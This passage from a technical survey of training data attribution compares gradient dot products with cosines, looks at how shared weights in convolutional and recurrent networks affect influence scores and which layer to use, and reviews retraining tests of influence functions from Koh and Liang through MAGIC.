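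Hanawa and colleagues present their tests as minimal requirements. A score that fails them is unsuitable for explanation by resemblance, but one that passes may still have other faults. This is a good reply to the objection that the tests are too easy, but it gives less support to their recommendation of Grad-Cos for practical use. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still followed that recommendation, mainly because of Grad-Cos's results on the three tests.

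### Does normalising help to predict the effects of training?

The first-order argument for Grad-Dot gives no reason to divide by the gradients' lengths, because a longer gradient moves the parameters further in one step. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, tested this by continuing to train finished models with and without individual examples. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds and compared them with the attribution scores on six tabular, image and text datasets.

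Grad-Dot generally matched the measured effects better than Grad-Cos, although the two were indistinguishable on one dataset. Both became less accurate as the additional training went on. Every method matched the measured effects much less closely for the image and text networks than for the tabular data. The experiment measures how sensitive a finished model is to an example, which can differ from what the example contributed during the original training.

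Dot products and cosines score almost the same in tests that retrain on random subsets. In *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), which studies image generators, one comparison gave an LDS of 5.14% for the dot product and 5.08% for the cosine, and another gave 16.00% and 16.04%. Yet *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that long gradients made some training images look influential for nearly every generated image, and that normalising the gradients reduced the problem. These results are compatible because an LDS depends on sums over many training examples, so removing a few images from the top of every list may hardly change it.

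Normalising gradients doesn't always remove training examples that score highly for every test example. If the test gradients are (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), a training gradient that points in the direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.96 with both, whatever its length. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, found this pattern in four music generators that they had fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second clips. They put the scores for each of 480 generated pieces on a common scale, then measured how much of the variation came from differences between the clips' average scores over all the pieces. For the larger version of InspireMusic, this share was 40.3% with Grad-Dot and 40.1% with Grad-Cos, compared with 0.2% expected by chance.

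A clip's average score had almost no correlation with the length of its gradient (between −0.06 and 0.15 with either method). The gradients of high-scoring clips pointed along the average direction of the output gradients. With the standard setting in these tests, TRAK reduced the share to between 2% and 4%, probably because its inverse matrix shrinks directions common to many training gradients.

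The shared influence is at least partly real. Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips with the highest average Grad-Dot scores and fine-tuned again. In all four models, this made the generated pieces less likely on average than removing 3,000 random clips did. Someone who wants to explain one particular piece may prefer to subtract the shared influence, but the scores would then leave out part of the effect of removing a clip.

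### What the cosine discards

Two training examples with gradients (0.02, 0) and (2, 0) both have a cosine of 1 with the test gradient (1, 0), but a small step on the second lowers the test loss a hundred times as much. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend normalising and think existing estimators overemphasise gradient length, but they caution that length has a significant effect on training. Without lengths, a score can rank examples by direction, but it can't estimate how much removing one would change the loss. Adding up cosines doesn't estimate the effect of removing a group either, because the sum treats all the gradients as equally long.

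Discarding the length makes more sense for gradients of the network's output than for gradients of the loss. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, in a network with one output and an ordinary linear last layer, two output gradients with a cosine of exactly 1 are identical. The output's derivative with respect to the final bias (a constant added to the output) is always 1, so two output gradients that point the same way must also have the same length. The loss's derivative with respect to that bias is the residual, so two loss gradients can have a cosine of exactly 1 even though the network fits one example well and the other badly.

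Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) found in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* that this difference is useful for finding mislabelled data. They started from a problem with the sign of the score. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Grad-Dot scores between correctly labelled reviews of the same class were almost always positive. Scores between reviews of different classes clustered tightly around zero and were about as often positive as negative.

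The explanation uses the last layer, where the dot product of two gradients is the dot product of their residuals times the dot product of their features. Suppose there are ten classes, and the model gives each example's correct label the same high probability and splits the rest evenly among the other nine.

| Probability of correct label | Residual product, same class | Residual product, different classes |
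|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0111 | −0.00123 |
| 0.99 | 0.000111 | −0.0000123 |

The residual product is nine times as large within a class as between classes, so small disturbances can more easily flip the sign of the between-class product. Nguyen and colleagues also write that the same-class product remains large as the model grows more confident, but by their own formula both products shrink equally fast. With two classes, as in the film reviews, the residual product between classes is always negative. If the film-review scores came from the last layer, their changing sign must have come from the features.

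Nguyen and colleagues used this to improve the search for labelling errors. The usual method averages a suspicious example's scores over a set of clean examples and flags the example if the average is strongly negative. Scores from unrelated classes add noise to that average. The class-based version computes a separate average for each class and keeps the lowest, because a mislabelled example should do most harm to the class it really belongs to. This version needs no more computation than the usual method.

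Nguyen and colleagues tested the class-based version by changing some of the labels in four text and code datasets and training BERT or a similar model on each. With influence functions, Grad-Dot and TracIn, it found errors more accurately and more consistently than the usual version, but it didn't help Grad-Cos. Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, and Grad-Cos ignores gradient length. This makes it lose a useful sign of error, but it also prevents a few clean examples with very long gradients from dominating the average, as they can with dot products. Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing only by the length of the clean example's gradient, which would prevent this problem and still take into account the length of the suspect example's gradient, but they leave that version for future work.

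## Weights shared across image positions and time steps

Convolutional and recurrent networks reuse their weights within each example, so the dot product of two gradients compares every use of a weight in one example with every use of it in the other. This affects both what counts as similar and how long the gradients are.

### Comparing every patch with every other patch

For a convolutional layer, let $a_p$ be the patch of the input at position $p$, and let $\delta_p$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs there. Each position adds one product to the gradient:

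$$g = \sum_p \delta_p\, a_p^\top.$$

For a second image with patches $a'_q$ and derivatives $\delta'_q$, the dot product becomes a double sum:

$$g\cdot g' = \sum_p\sum_q\,(a_p\cdot a'_q)\,(\delta_p\cdot\delta'_q).$$

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) derives the same formula for text, where $p$ and $q$ are token positions. The positions don't have to match, so an ear at the top left of one photograph can count as similar to an ear at the bottom right of another. Logistic regression on raw pixels, by contrast, only compares pixels at the same position.

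Take a single filter with two weights, and two patches per image. The test image contains (1, 0) with derivative 1 and (0, 1) with derivative −1. The training image contains the same two patches, but both have derivative 1. The four terms of the double sum are:

| | Training patch (1, 0), derivative 1 | Training patch (0, 1), derivative 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test patch (1, 0), derivative 1 | 1 | 0 |
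| Test patch (0, 1), derivative −1 | 0 | −1 |

The score is zero, even though the images contain identical patches, because a small step on the training image weakens the filter's response to both patches. This lowers the test image's loss through one position and raises it equally through the other. Unequal curvature can make the score nonzero. If the loss has curvature 1 in the first weight and 4 in the second, the influence function (without the factor $1/n$) gives $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$.

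Comparing an image with itself gives the squared length of its gradient. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) uses this to find gradient lengths without computing the gradients. If 16 positions have the same patch and the same derivative, the gradient is 16 times as long as one position's contribution. If the patches are perpendicular to each other, it is only 4 times as long. A photograph of a brick wall could therefore have a long gradient because its patches repeat.

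The derivatives at each position can come from a single loss computed after all positions are combined, or from a separate loss term for each position. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) distinguishes these two cases and proposes a version of K-FAC for each. A typical image classifier has one residual per image, so if it fits the image well, the derivatives are small at every position. A language model has a residual for every token it predicts, so one badly predicted token can dominate the gradient of an otherwise well-predicted text.

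The double sum can also save memory, because it can be computed without storing any gradients. One backward pass supplies the inputs and derivatives for a whole batch, so *Data Shapley in One Training Run* can compute TracIn's ideal score at every training step instead of at a few checkpoints. With $T$ positions, the method needs less memory than the gradients if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small has 2.36 million weights, and $2T^2$ is 2.10 million for a text of 1,024 tokens, so the saving is slight, and it disappears for longer texts. According to the operation count in *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), doubling the length of the texts also quadruples the work for each pair.

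### One weight used at every time step

In a recurrent network, the sum runs over time steps. Write the hidden state as $h_t = \tanh(s_t)$ with $s_t = Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t$, and let $A_k = \partial s_k/\partial s_{k-1}$ be the Jacobian of one step. If the loss depends only on the final state, the gradient for the recurrent weights is

$$\nabla_W\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(A_{t+1}^\top A_{t+2}^\top\cdots A_T^\top\,\delta_T\big)\,h_{t-1}^\top .$$

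The term for an early step contains a long product of Jacobians, which can grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The simplest case has one weight and no tanh: $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from $h_0=0$. Let the first input be 1 and all later inputs 0. The output is then $h_T = w^{T-1}$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dh_T}{dw} = (T-1)\,w^{T-2}.$$

Each of the $T-1$ uses of the weight on a nonzero state contributes $w^{T-2}$.

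| Length of sequence | $w = 0.9$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.87 | 9 | 19.3 |
| 30 | 1.52 | 29 | 418 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 99 | 1,130,000 |

Suppose two training sequences have equal residuals and lengths 10 and 30. At $w=1.1$, the longer one has a dot product about 22 times as large with every test case. At $w=0.9$, the shorter one's dot product is about two and a half times as large. An influence function would preserve these ratios, because with one parameter the inverse Hessian is the same number for every example. Grad-Cos would give both sequences the same score.

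The first-order estimate is worst for the sequence with the highest score. That score is correct for an extremely small step, but not for a realistic one. Take a step of size 0.001 at $w=1.1$ with a residual of 1. For the sequence of length 10, the estimate predicts that the output falls by 0.37, and the actual fall is 0.35. For length 30, it predicts a fall of 175, but the output starts at only 15.9 and falls almost to zero.

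Real recurrent networks partly limit this growth. The slope of tanh is at most 1, and LSTMs have gates that help carry information over many steps. But the balance between early and late steps remains delicate. In *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020) derived the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide recurrent network. With the activation function $\max(0,x)$ and sequences of 100 steps, slightly larger starting weights could make the kernel depend mostly on the first inputs, and slightly smaller ones mostly on the last.

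At infinite width, only pairs of steps that are equally far from the end of their sequences contribute to the double sum, because all other pairs average out to zero. For sequences of equal length, the kernel is then the same whether the network shares its weights over time or has separate weights for each step.

That result may not carry over to networks of ordinary size. On 56 small time-series datasets, a classifier built on the infinite-width kernel averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 56% to 70% for three kinds of trained recurrent network. This gap means that the kernel and the trained networks often make different predictions, so scores from the kernel would explain the trained networks' behavior poorly.

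### Choosing a layer

The dot product of two full gradients is the sum of the dot products for each layer. To save computation, researchers often keep only the last layer's term, as Garima and colleagues did when they tested TracIn on mislabelled images. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a bad choice for text classifiers because of a "cancellation effect".

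Suppose 1,000 training examples all affect the same bias, and half push it up by 1 while the other half push it down by 1. The bias doesn't move, yet every example gets a sizeable score through it. Yeh and colleagues measure this by comparing the total length of the training gradients with the distance that the parameters $W$ actually move between checkpoints $c$:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c\sum_i\|\nabla_W\ell(z_i;\theta_c)\|}{\sum_c\|W_{c+1}-W_c\|}.$$

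In a small convolutional network trained on the AGNews texts, the 102 biases had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the roughly 21,000 weights outside the embedding layer. The biases moved about a sixth as far as those weights, but their gradients had a greater total length.

To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples that TracIn ranked as most helpful for a test case, retrained, and recorded the change in the output for the correct class. They did the same with the most harmful examples. If the scores are good, the output should fall in the first case and rise in the second. These are the results without biases, averaged over different numbers of removed examples:

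| Layers used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Helpful removed | Harmful removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Removing the examples rated harmful by last-layer scores made the output worse. Adding the biases back to the scores from all layers reduced the two effects to −0.036 and +0.011. The embedding layer did about as well as all the layers together, so the main finding is that the later layers did badly.

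The embedding layer stores one vector for each word. Its input at each position is a vector with a single 1 that marks the word, so in the double sum $a_p\cdot a'_q$ is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise. Only matching words therefore contribute, a point also made in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025). Yeh and colleagues' method, TracIn-WE, adds up $\delta_p\cdot\delta'_q$ over these matches.

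The score depends on context as well as on shared words, because the derivatives are backpropagated through all the later layers. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained the word "not". The word's contribution was 0.34 when both pairs used it to negate a verb and had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Texts with no words in common can still have a nonzero score, because BERT adds the same start and end tokens to every input.

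The scores also show which words matter. One training comment labelled non-toxic scored −9.2 for a toxic test comment, and the shared word "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of that. The same training comment scored −3.45 for another toxic comment, almost entirely because of the word "end".

Yeh and colleagues then ran removal tests on BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The first number in each cell is the change after removing helpful examples, and the second is the change after removing harmful ones. The last column shows a simple baseline that multiplies word overlap by the dot product of the residuals.

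| Task and model | TracIn, last layer | TracIn-WE | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.100 / +0.149 | −0.067 / +0.063 |
| AGNews, BERT | −0.021 / +0.028 | −0.166 / +0.130 | −0.090 / +0.072 |
| MNLI, BERT | +0.006 / +0.026 | −0.198 / +0.169 | −0.004 / +0.005 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | +0.001 / +0.003 | −0.030 / +0.033 | −0.001 / +0.006 |

On the first two tasks, they removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training texts. The word-overlap baseline clearly beat the last layer on these tasks, so matching words probably explains part of TracIn-WE's success. Word matching can't explain the result on MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another and word overlap was useless. For MNLI they removed up to 5,000 examples and used a faster version of TracIn-WE that keeps only the ten words with the longest gradients in each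 text. The evidence from RoBERTa is weak because the standard deviations (0.014 to 0.022) are nearly as large as the differences.

These results make a strong case against using the last layer in BERT classifiers, but they don't prove that cancellation is the reason. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, give a counterexample. If a clean training example pushes a weight up by 1 and a mislabelled one pushes it down by 1, the cancellation ratio is infinite, even though this weight distinguishes the two examples.

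Vitel and Chhabra also tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on eight language tasks with added label noise. They scored each training example by its effect on the whole validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained. The embeddings did have the least cancellation, but across layers the cancellation ratio correlated only weakly with accuracy after retraining (between −0.3 and 0.3). Early and middle attention layers often worked better than the embeddings. For Llama 3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat removing examples at random.

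The final layer did worst in most of these tests too, but partly because of how the scores were combined. TracIn on Mistral 7B's final layer rose from twelfth place to first when the scores were combined by vote instead of averaged, with each validation example voting for the training examples it scored lowest. Finding data that harm a model overall is also a different task from finding the examples behind one prediction, so the best layer for one may not be best for the other. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) even treats the output layer as the most reliable signal, arguing that backpropagation adds noise as it moves to earlier layers.

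### Removing blocks of time

When data are recorded over time, it is also unclear what to count as one example. If a sensor records the temperature every minute, removing one reading changes little because its neighbours are nearly the same. In a recurrent network, removing a reading also changes the hidden state at every later step. *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) therefore removes whole blocks. A block can be one complete sequence, such as a patient's hospital stay, or the same stretch of $K$ consecutive steps in every sequence.

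They give each sequence $i$ and step $t$ its own weight in the loss, and remove a block $B$ by setting its weights to zero. With $H$ as the Hessian of the summed loss, the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\theta_{-B}-\theta \;\approx\; H^{-1}\sum_{(i,t)\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_t^{(i)}.$$

This is the usual influence estimate for removing a group. It keeps the hidden states from the original training run, so when the removed stretch is in the middle of a sequence, it leaves out how the removal changes later states. To estimate the inverse Hessian, Alaa and van der Schaar use a series like LiSSA's, but sample only the parts of sequences before the removed stretch, where the hidden states are still valid. When the removed stretch comes early, the Hessian is therefore estimated from very short pieces of data.

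They wanted to put confidence intervals around predictions. They estimate how the network would change without each block, then set the interval's width from the spread of the resulting predictions and the errors on the removed data. A theorem guarantees that intervals with nominal 90% coverage contain the true value at least 80% of the time, if the blocks are as long as the time the data take to become independent of their past.

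The theorem assumes exact retraining, so it doesn't cover the influence estimates. Its proof also splits each sequence into adjacent segments and treats them as independent, even though the last reading of one segment is only one step before the first reading of the next. In many series, such as an ordinary autoregression, the dependence between readings weakens as they get further apart but never reaches zero.

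In a test on 5,833 hospital stays of up to ten days, the intervals contained the true white blood cell count 94.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two rival methods reached 83.6% and 49.2%, with much narrower intervals. High coverage doesn't show that the influence estimates are accurate, because an interval can be wide enough even if the estimates for individual patients are wrong. In every experiment, the block length equaled the sequence length, so only the removal of complete sequences was tested. *TimeInf* (2024) instead extends influence functions to single time points in data where each value depends on earlier ones.

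Alaa and van der Schaar left the comparison of their estimates with retrained parameters to future work. Retraining tests of influence scores on recurrent networks are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from class tests such as those of Hanawa and colleagues, in which normalising the gradients greatly improved the results for Bi-LSTMs. Those tests can't show whether a long sequence with a high score had a large effect on training. Retraining could, and it would be feasible for networks that small.

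## Retraining tests on convolutional networks

Researchers have run retraining tests on convolutional networks since 2017, when Koh and Liang included one in their paper on influence functions to check whether the scores would still be useful for a network that violates the formula's assumptions.

Their network had seven sets of convolutional layers but only 2,616 parameters, so that they could afford to retrain it many times. It learned to classify handwritten digits from a tenth of the MNIST training set. After 500,000 steps of Adam, or more than 40,000 passes over the data, training still hadn't converged. Another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. They then tested the scores as follows:

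1. Pick a test image that the network misclassifies and compute the influence score of every training image with conjugate gradients.
2. Take the 100 training images with the largest absolute scores.
3. Remove one of them, continue training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, and record the change in test loss. Repeat this for each of the 100.

The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This was encouraging because the network had neither converged nor reached a point where the loss curves upward in every direction. But the network had about half as many parameters as training images, whereas most modern networks have far more parameters than images.

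Koh and Liang found further support in an attack on their classifier of dogs and fish. They used influence functions to find changes to a training image, too small to see, that would raise the loss on a chosen test image, then retrained the model. For 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction. When they altered ten for each test image, all but one of the 591 predictions flipped. However, they retrained only the top layer, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, so the attack is weak evidence about influence scores for a whole network.

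### From Iris to ImageNet

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far the result extends. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. Their network had one hidden layer of five units, small enough for them to compute and invert the exact Hessian, so any errors could not come from a poor inverse. They took the test flower with the highest loss, removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, and continued training for 7,500 steps after each removal.

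The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001, and the parameter changes estimated by the formula were much further from the real ones. Like damping, weight decay raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by the same amount, but it also applies during retraining, so it limits the real parameter change as well as the estimated one.

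The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as network width grew from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell with depth. Stronger weight decay partly offset this, raising the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 in one of the deeper networks.

Basu and colleagues partly blame the formula's errors on the higher curvature of deep networks, but high curvature alone can't make the formula wrong. Multiplying every loss by ten multiplies both the Hessian and the gradients by ten, so the estimated parameter change stays the same. In the three-point regression, the error came from how much removing a point changed the curvature.

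For larger convolutional networks, Basu and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. LeNet is an early convolutional network, the VGG networks are deeper stacks of convolutional layers, and the ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss. They then removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the Spearman correlations:

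| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
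| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network was modelled on Koh and Liang's, and its results agree with theirs. On MNIST, the correlation for the highest-loss image falls steadily as the networks get larger, to 0.22 for ResNet-50. Removing groups of images didn't help. The correlations for ResNet-18 on MNIST were then between 0.01 and 0.21. Correlations were also low for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

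The largest test used a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and removed the 50 most influential training images for each, one at a time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the influence scores and the measured effects of retraining were both below 0.15. Many of the top-ranked images for the fox looked reasonable, such as a red wolf and a dingo, but they also included an iguana and an elephant. Plausible examples therefore do not guarantee that the scores predict the effects of retraining, and this limit also applies to the class tests of Hanawa and colleagues.

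### Exceptions to the pattern

Depth alone doesn't explain how influence functions performed on CIFAR-10. They worked better for VGG13 on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and the same was true for ResNet-18 on the highest-loss image. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because networks trained on CIFAR-10 are less over-parameterised. But a ResNet-18 has about the same number of parameters on both datasets, and CIFAR-10 has slightly fewer training images, so the explanation works only if harder images use up more of the network's capacity.

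Weight decay didn't always help either. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 reached 0.73 and 0.69 without it, compared with 0.63 and 0.42 with it. This is good evidence that a deep network can have fairly accurate scores without weight decay. It is only weak evidence that weight decay does harm, because with just 40 training images, a gap as large as ResNet-18's would arise by chance about one time in ten. LeNet's fall from 0.69 to 0.09 is too large to be due to chance.

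The correlations also depended on the test image. They were lower for median-loss images than for high-loss ones in nine of the eleven comparisons with weight decay, so the scores usually did worse on ordinary images, such as a typical photograph labelled "cat".

In a separate experiment on the small MNIST network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across high-loss test images. The values for LeNet and VGG13 on the highest-loss MNIST image (0.51 and 0.44) fall inside that range, so one test image isn't enough to show that these networks are worse. The values for VGG14 and the ResNets fall below it.

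### How reliable was the retraining?

Following Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues retrained the network from its trained parameters instead of from scratch. This saves much computation, but it assumes that the network would hardly change if training continued on the full data.

They checked that assumption on ImageNet by training for two more epochs, as in the test itself, but without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by as much as 0.679.

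A shift that is the same in all 50 retrained networks would not lower the correlation, because correlations ignore a constant added to every value. But Basu and colleagues report high variability between the retraining results. If this random variation had 100 times the variance of the true effects, a perfect method would get a Pearson correlation of only 0.10 from one retraining per example, 0.71 from 100 and 0.95 from 1,000, by the formula that Vary and colleagues use for random subsets. A correlation below 0.15 on ImageNet could therefore result from bad scores, or from good scores and noisy retraining. Basu and colleagues question whether removing single examples can give a reliable reference at this scale, and suggest removing groups.

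They also compared continued training with retraining from scratch. The two methods produced similar parameters, and the influence scores had similar correlations with the results of both. That supports using continued training as a shortcut for networks that have converged, but their ImageNet network was still changing.

The main tests were also limited to the highest-scoring training images. On the small MNIST network, the scores predicted the retraining results well for the top 100 images, but much less well for 100 images around the 30th percentile. Those lower scores are close together, so a little noise can scramble their order. A test of only the top images can confirm that their order is roughly right, but it misses any influential image that the method ranked too low.

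### Fifty repetitions on Iris

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspected that the testing procedure caused much of the apparent failure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to its lack of statistical tests.

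The two experiments differ in another way that could explain the result. Epifano and colleagues used gradients from only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer is again logistic regression, where influence functions work well. In their depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer had the same number of parameters however deep the network was. Their result shows that depth does little harm to last-layer scores on Iris, but it doesn't refute a decline in scores for the whole network.

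They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on larger datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, repeating each experiment ten times. Their results were no better than those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation was significant only for the fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. A Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights, had given the best scores on Iris but had no advantage on these datasets.

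Epifano and colleagues also criticise the Spearman correlation. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, one on Iris where the predicted and actual effects agree closely apart from their scale, and one on MNIST where they differ considerably. The criticism is fair when the size of an effect matters. But it shows that a rank correlation can be high when the estimates are poor, so it can't explain why the correlations for large networks are low.

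Their evidence on retraining is more relevant. After removing a training example, they continued training and plotted the test loss, which settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They interpret the jumps as a sign that the network left its starting minimum, whereas influence functions assume that it stays nearby. The effect of a removal is also much smaller on MNIST, because each example has a weight of 1/60,000 in the average loss, compared with 1/150 on Iris.

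Epifano and colleagues conclude that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. They offer no evidence that the explanations are accurate either, and they acknowledge that they couldn't determine where or why the tests break down. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) likewise notes that some reported failures can depend on how researchers ran the evaluation. Finding the cause requires separating the possible sources of disagreement, which *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) divides into five.

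### Averaging over seeds or fixing them

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out tests like those of Basu and colleagues are noisy rather than broken. For a small network trained on the concrete dataset, predictions that matched averages over many seeds were almost uncorrelated with individual retraining runs. This supports the suspicion about ImageNet but doesn't confirm it, because a small network trained on tabular data may behave differently from a ResNet-50.

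The researchers also tested averaging with a vision transformer by removing the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that influence functions rated most harmful to the validation loss, then retraining. Test accuracy rose more when they averaged the scores over ten models than when they used a single model's scores. The experiment measured how removing a group of images affected overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the scores were right about any particular prediction.

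Kreer and colleagues found that all the methods they tested on ResNet-9 became more accurate when the training set was a smaller part of CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that each image then has a larger effect relative to the random variation between training runs.

The alternative to averaging is to fix the random seed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

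$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the result of retraining on a changed dataset and $\hat f$ is the prediction. The variance comes from the random seed, so no attribution method can reduce it if training is random. Fixing the seed, as the MAGIC method does, makes the variance zero.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* raises two objections to fixed seeds. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change in the data may send the network to a different region of parameter space. And if removing an image shortens the dataset, every later image moves to a different place in the batches. MAGIC addresses the first problem by requiring smooth training, and avoids the second by keeping removed images in their batches with a loss weight of zero.

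### Accuracy on ResNet-9 in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, most tests removed random groups of training images and reported the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This score is less affected by random variation than a leave-one-out test, but it gives little information about any single image.

Part of the earlier failure may have come from how the inverse Hessian was approximated. Basu and colleagues used LiSSA for their large networks, and it may have stopped too early. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that scores based on EK-FAC tend to do poorly on networks with convolutional layers. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings with scores from a single model. Its 0.6 on the convolutional network came from averaging over several models, so the better inverse may not account for all of the gain over EK-FAC. Because of noise, even a perfect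 method would reach only about 0.77 on the ResNet-9 tests that Vary and colleagues analysed. If the test of ASTRA on the convolutional network was as noisy, its 0.6 is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

MAGIC does better still when the seed is fixed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested it on a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They repeated the experiment with ten seeds and used 300 retrained models for each share of the data removed. The LDS was 0.909 when they removed a random 1% of the images and 0.778 when they removed 5%. The 1% result is slightly below the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported.

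Chen and colleagues share MAGIC's backward passes between test images. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can take a weighted sum of many test losses and return the same weighted sum of their influence scores. They run a limited number of these passes and estimate each test image's scores as the closest match they can get by combining the results. Finding that match also requires one forward pass through training for each backward pass.

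Two versions of the method choose the weighted sums differently. MAGE tries to reproduce the whole table of scores with the smallest total squared error. SPELL gives every test image equal importance. These are the results for 500 test images:

| Method | Backward passes | Relative error in the table | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
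| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With 100 passes, MAGE reproduces the table far more accurately than SPELL but predicts retraining less well. This can happen when a few test images with very large scores dominate the table. Suppose one test image has a score vector of length 10, another has a vector of length 1, and the two are perpendicular. Using a single pass on the first image leaves an error of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 10%, of the table's total length. But that pass gives no information about the second image, so even with perfect scores for the first, the average correlation is only 0.5.

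Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model similar to GPT-2 on short stories. MAGIC's LDS was above 0.99 whether they removed 1% or 5% of the training examples, so its lower accuracy on ResNet-9 isn't inherent to first-order estimates. The language model started from trained parameters and had only 2,048 training examples, whereas the ResNet-9 learned from scratch. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

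It is now possible to predict quite accurately how removing a few hundred random training images affects a ResNet-9 with a fixed seed, but this takes one backward pass per test image. Predictions for an average over seeds are less accurate, and sharing passes between test images lowers the LDS to less than half of MAGIC's. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-50 or on ImageNet, and removing 1% of CIFAR-10 means removing 500 images at once. Their results therefore don't show whether any score can identify the single photograph that most influences a large image classifier.

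## Why influence scores and retrained networks disagree

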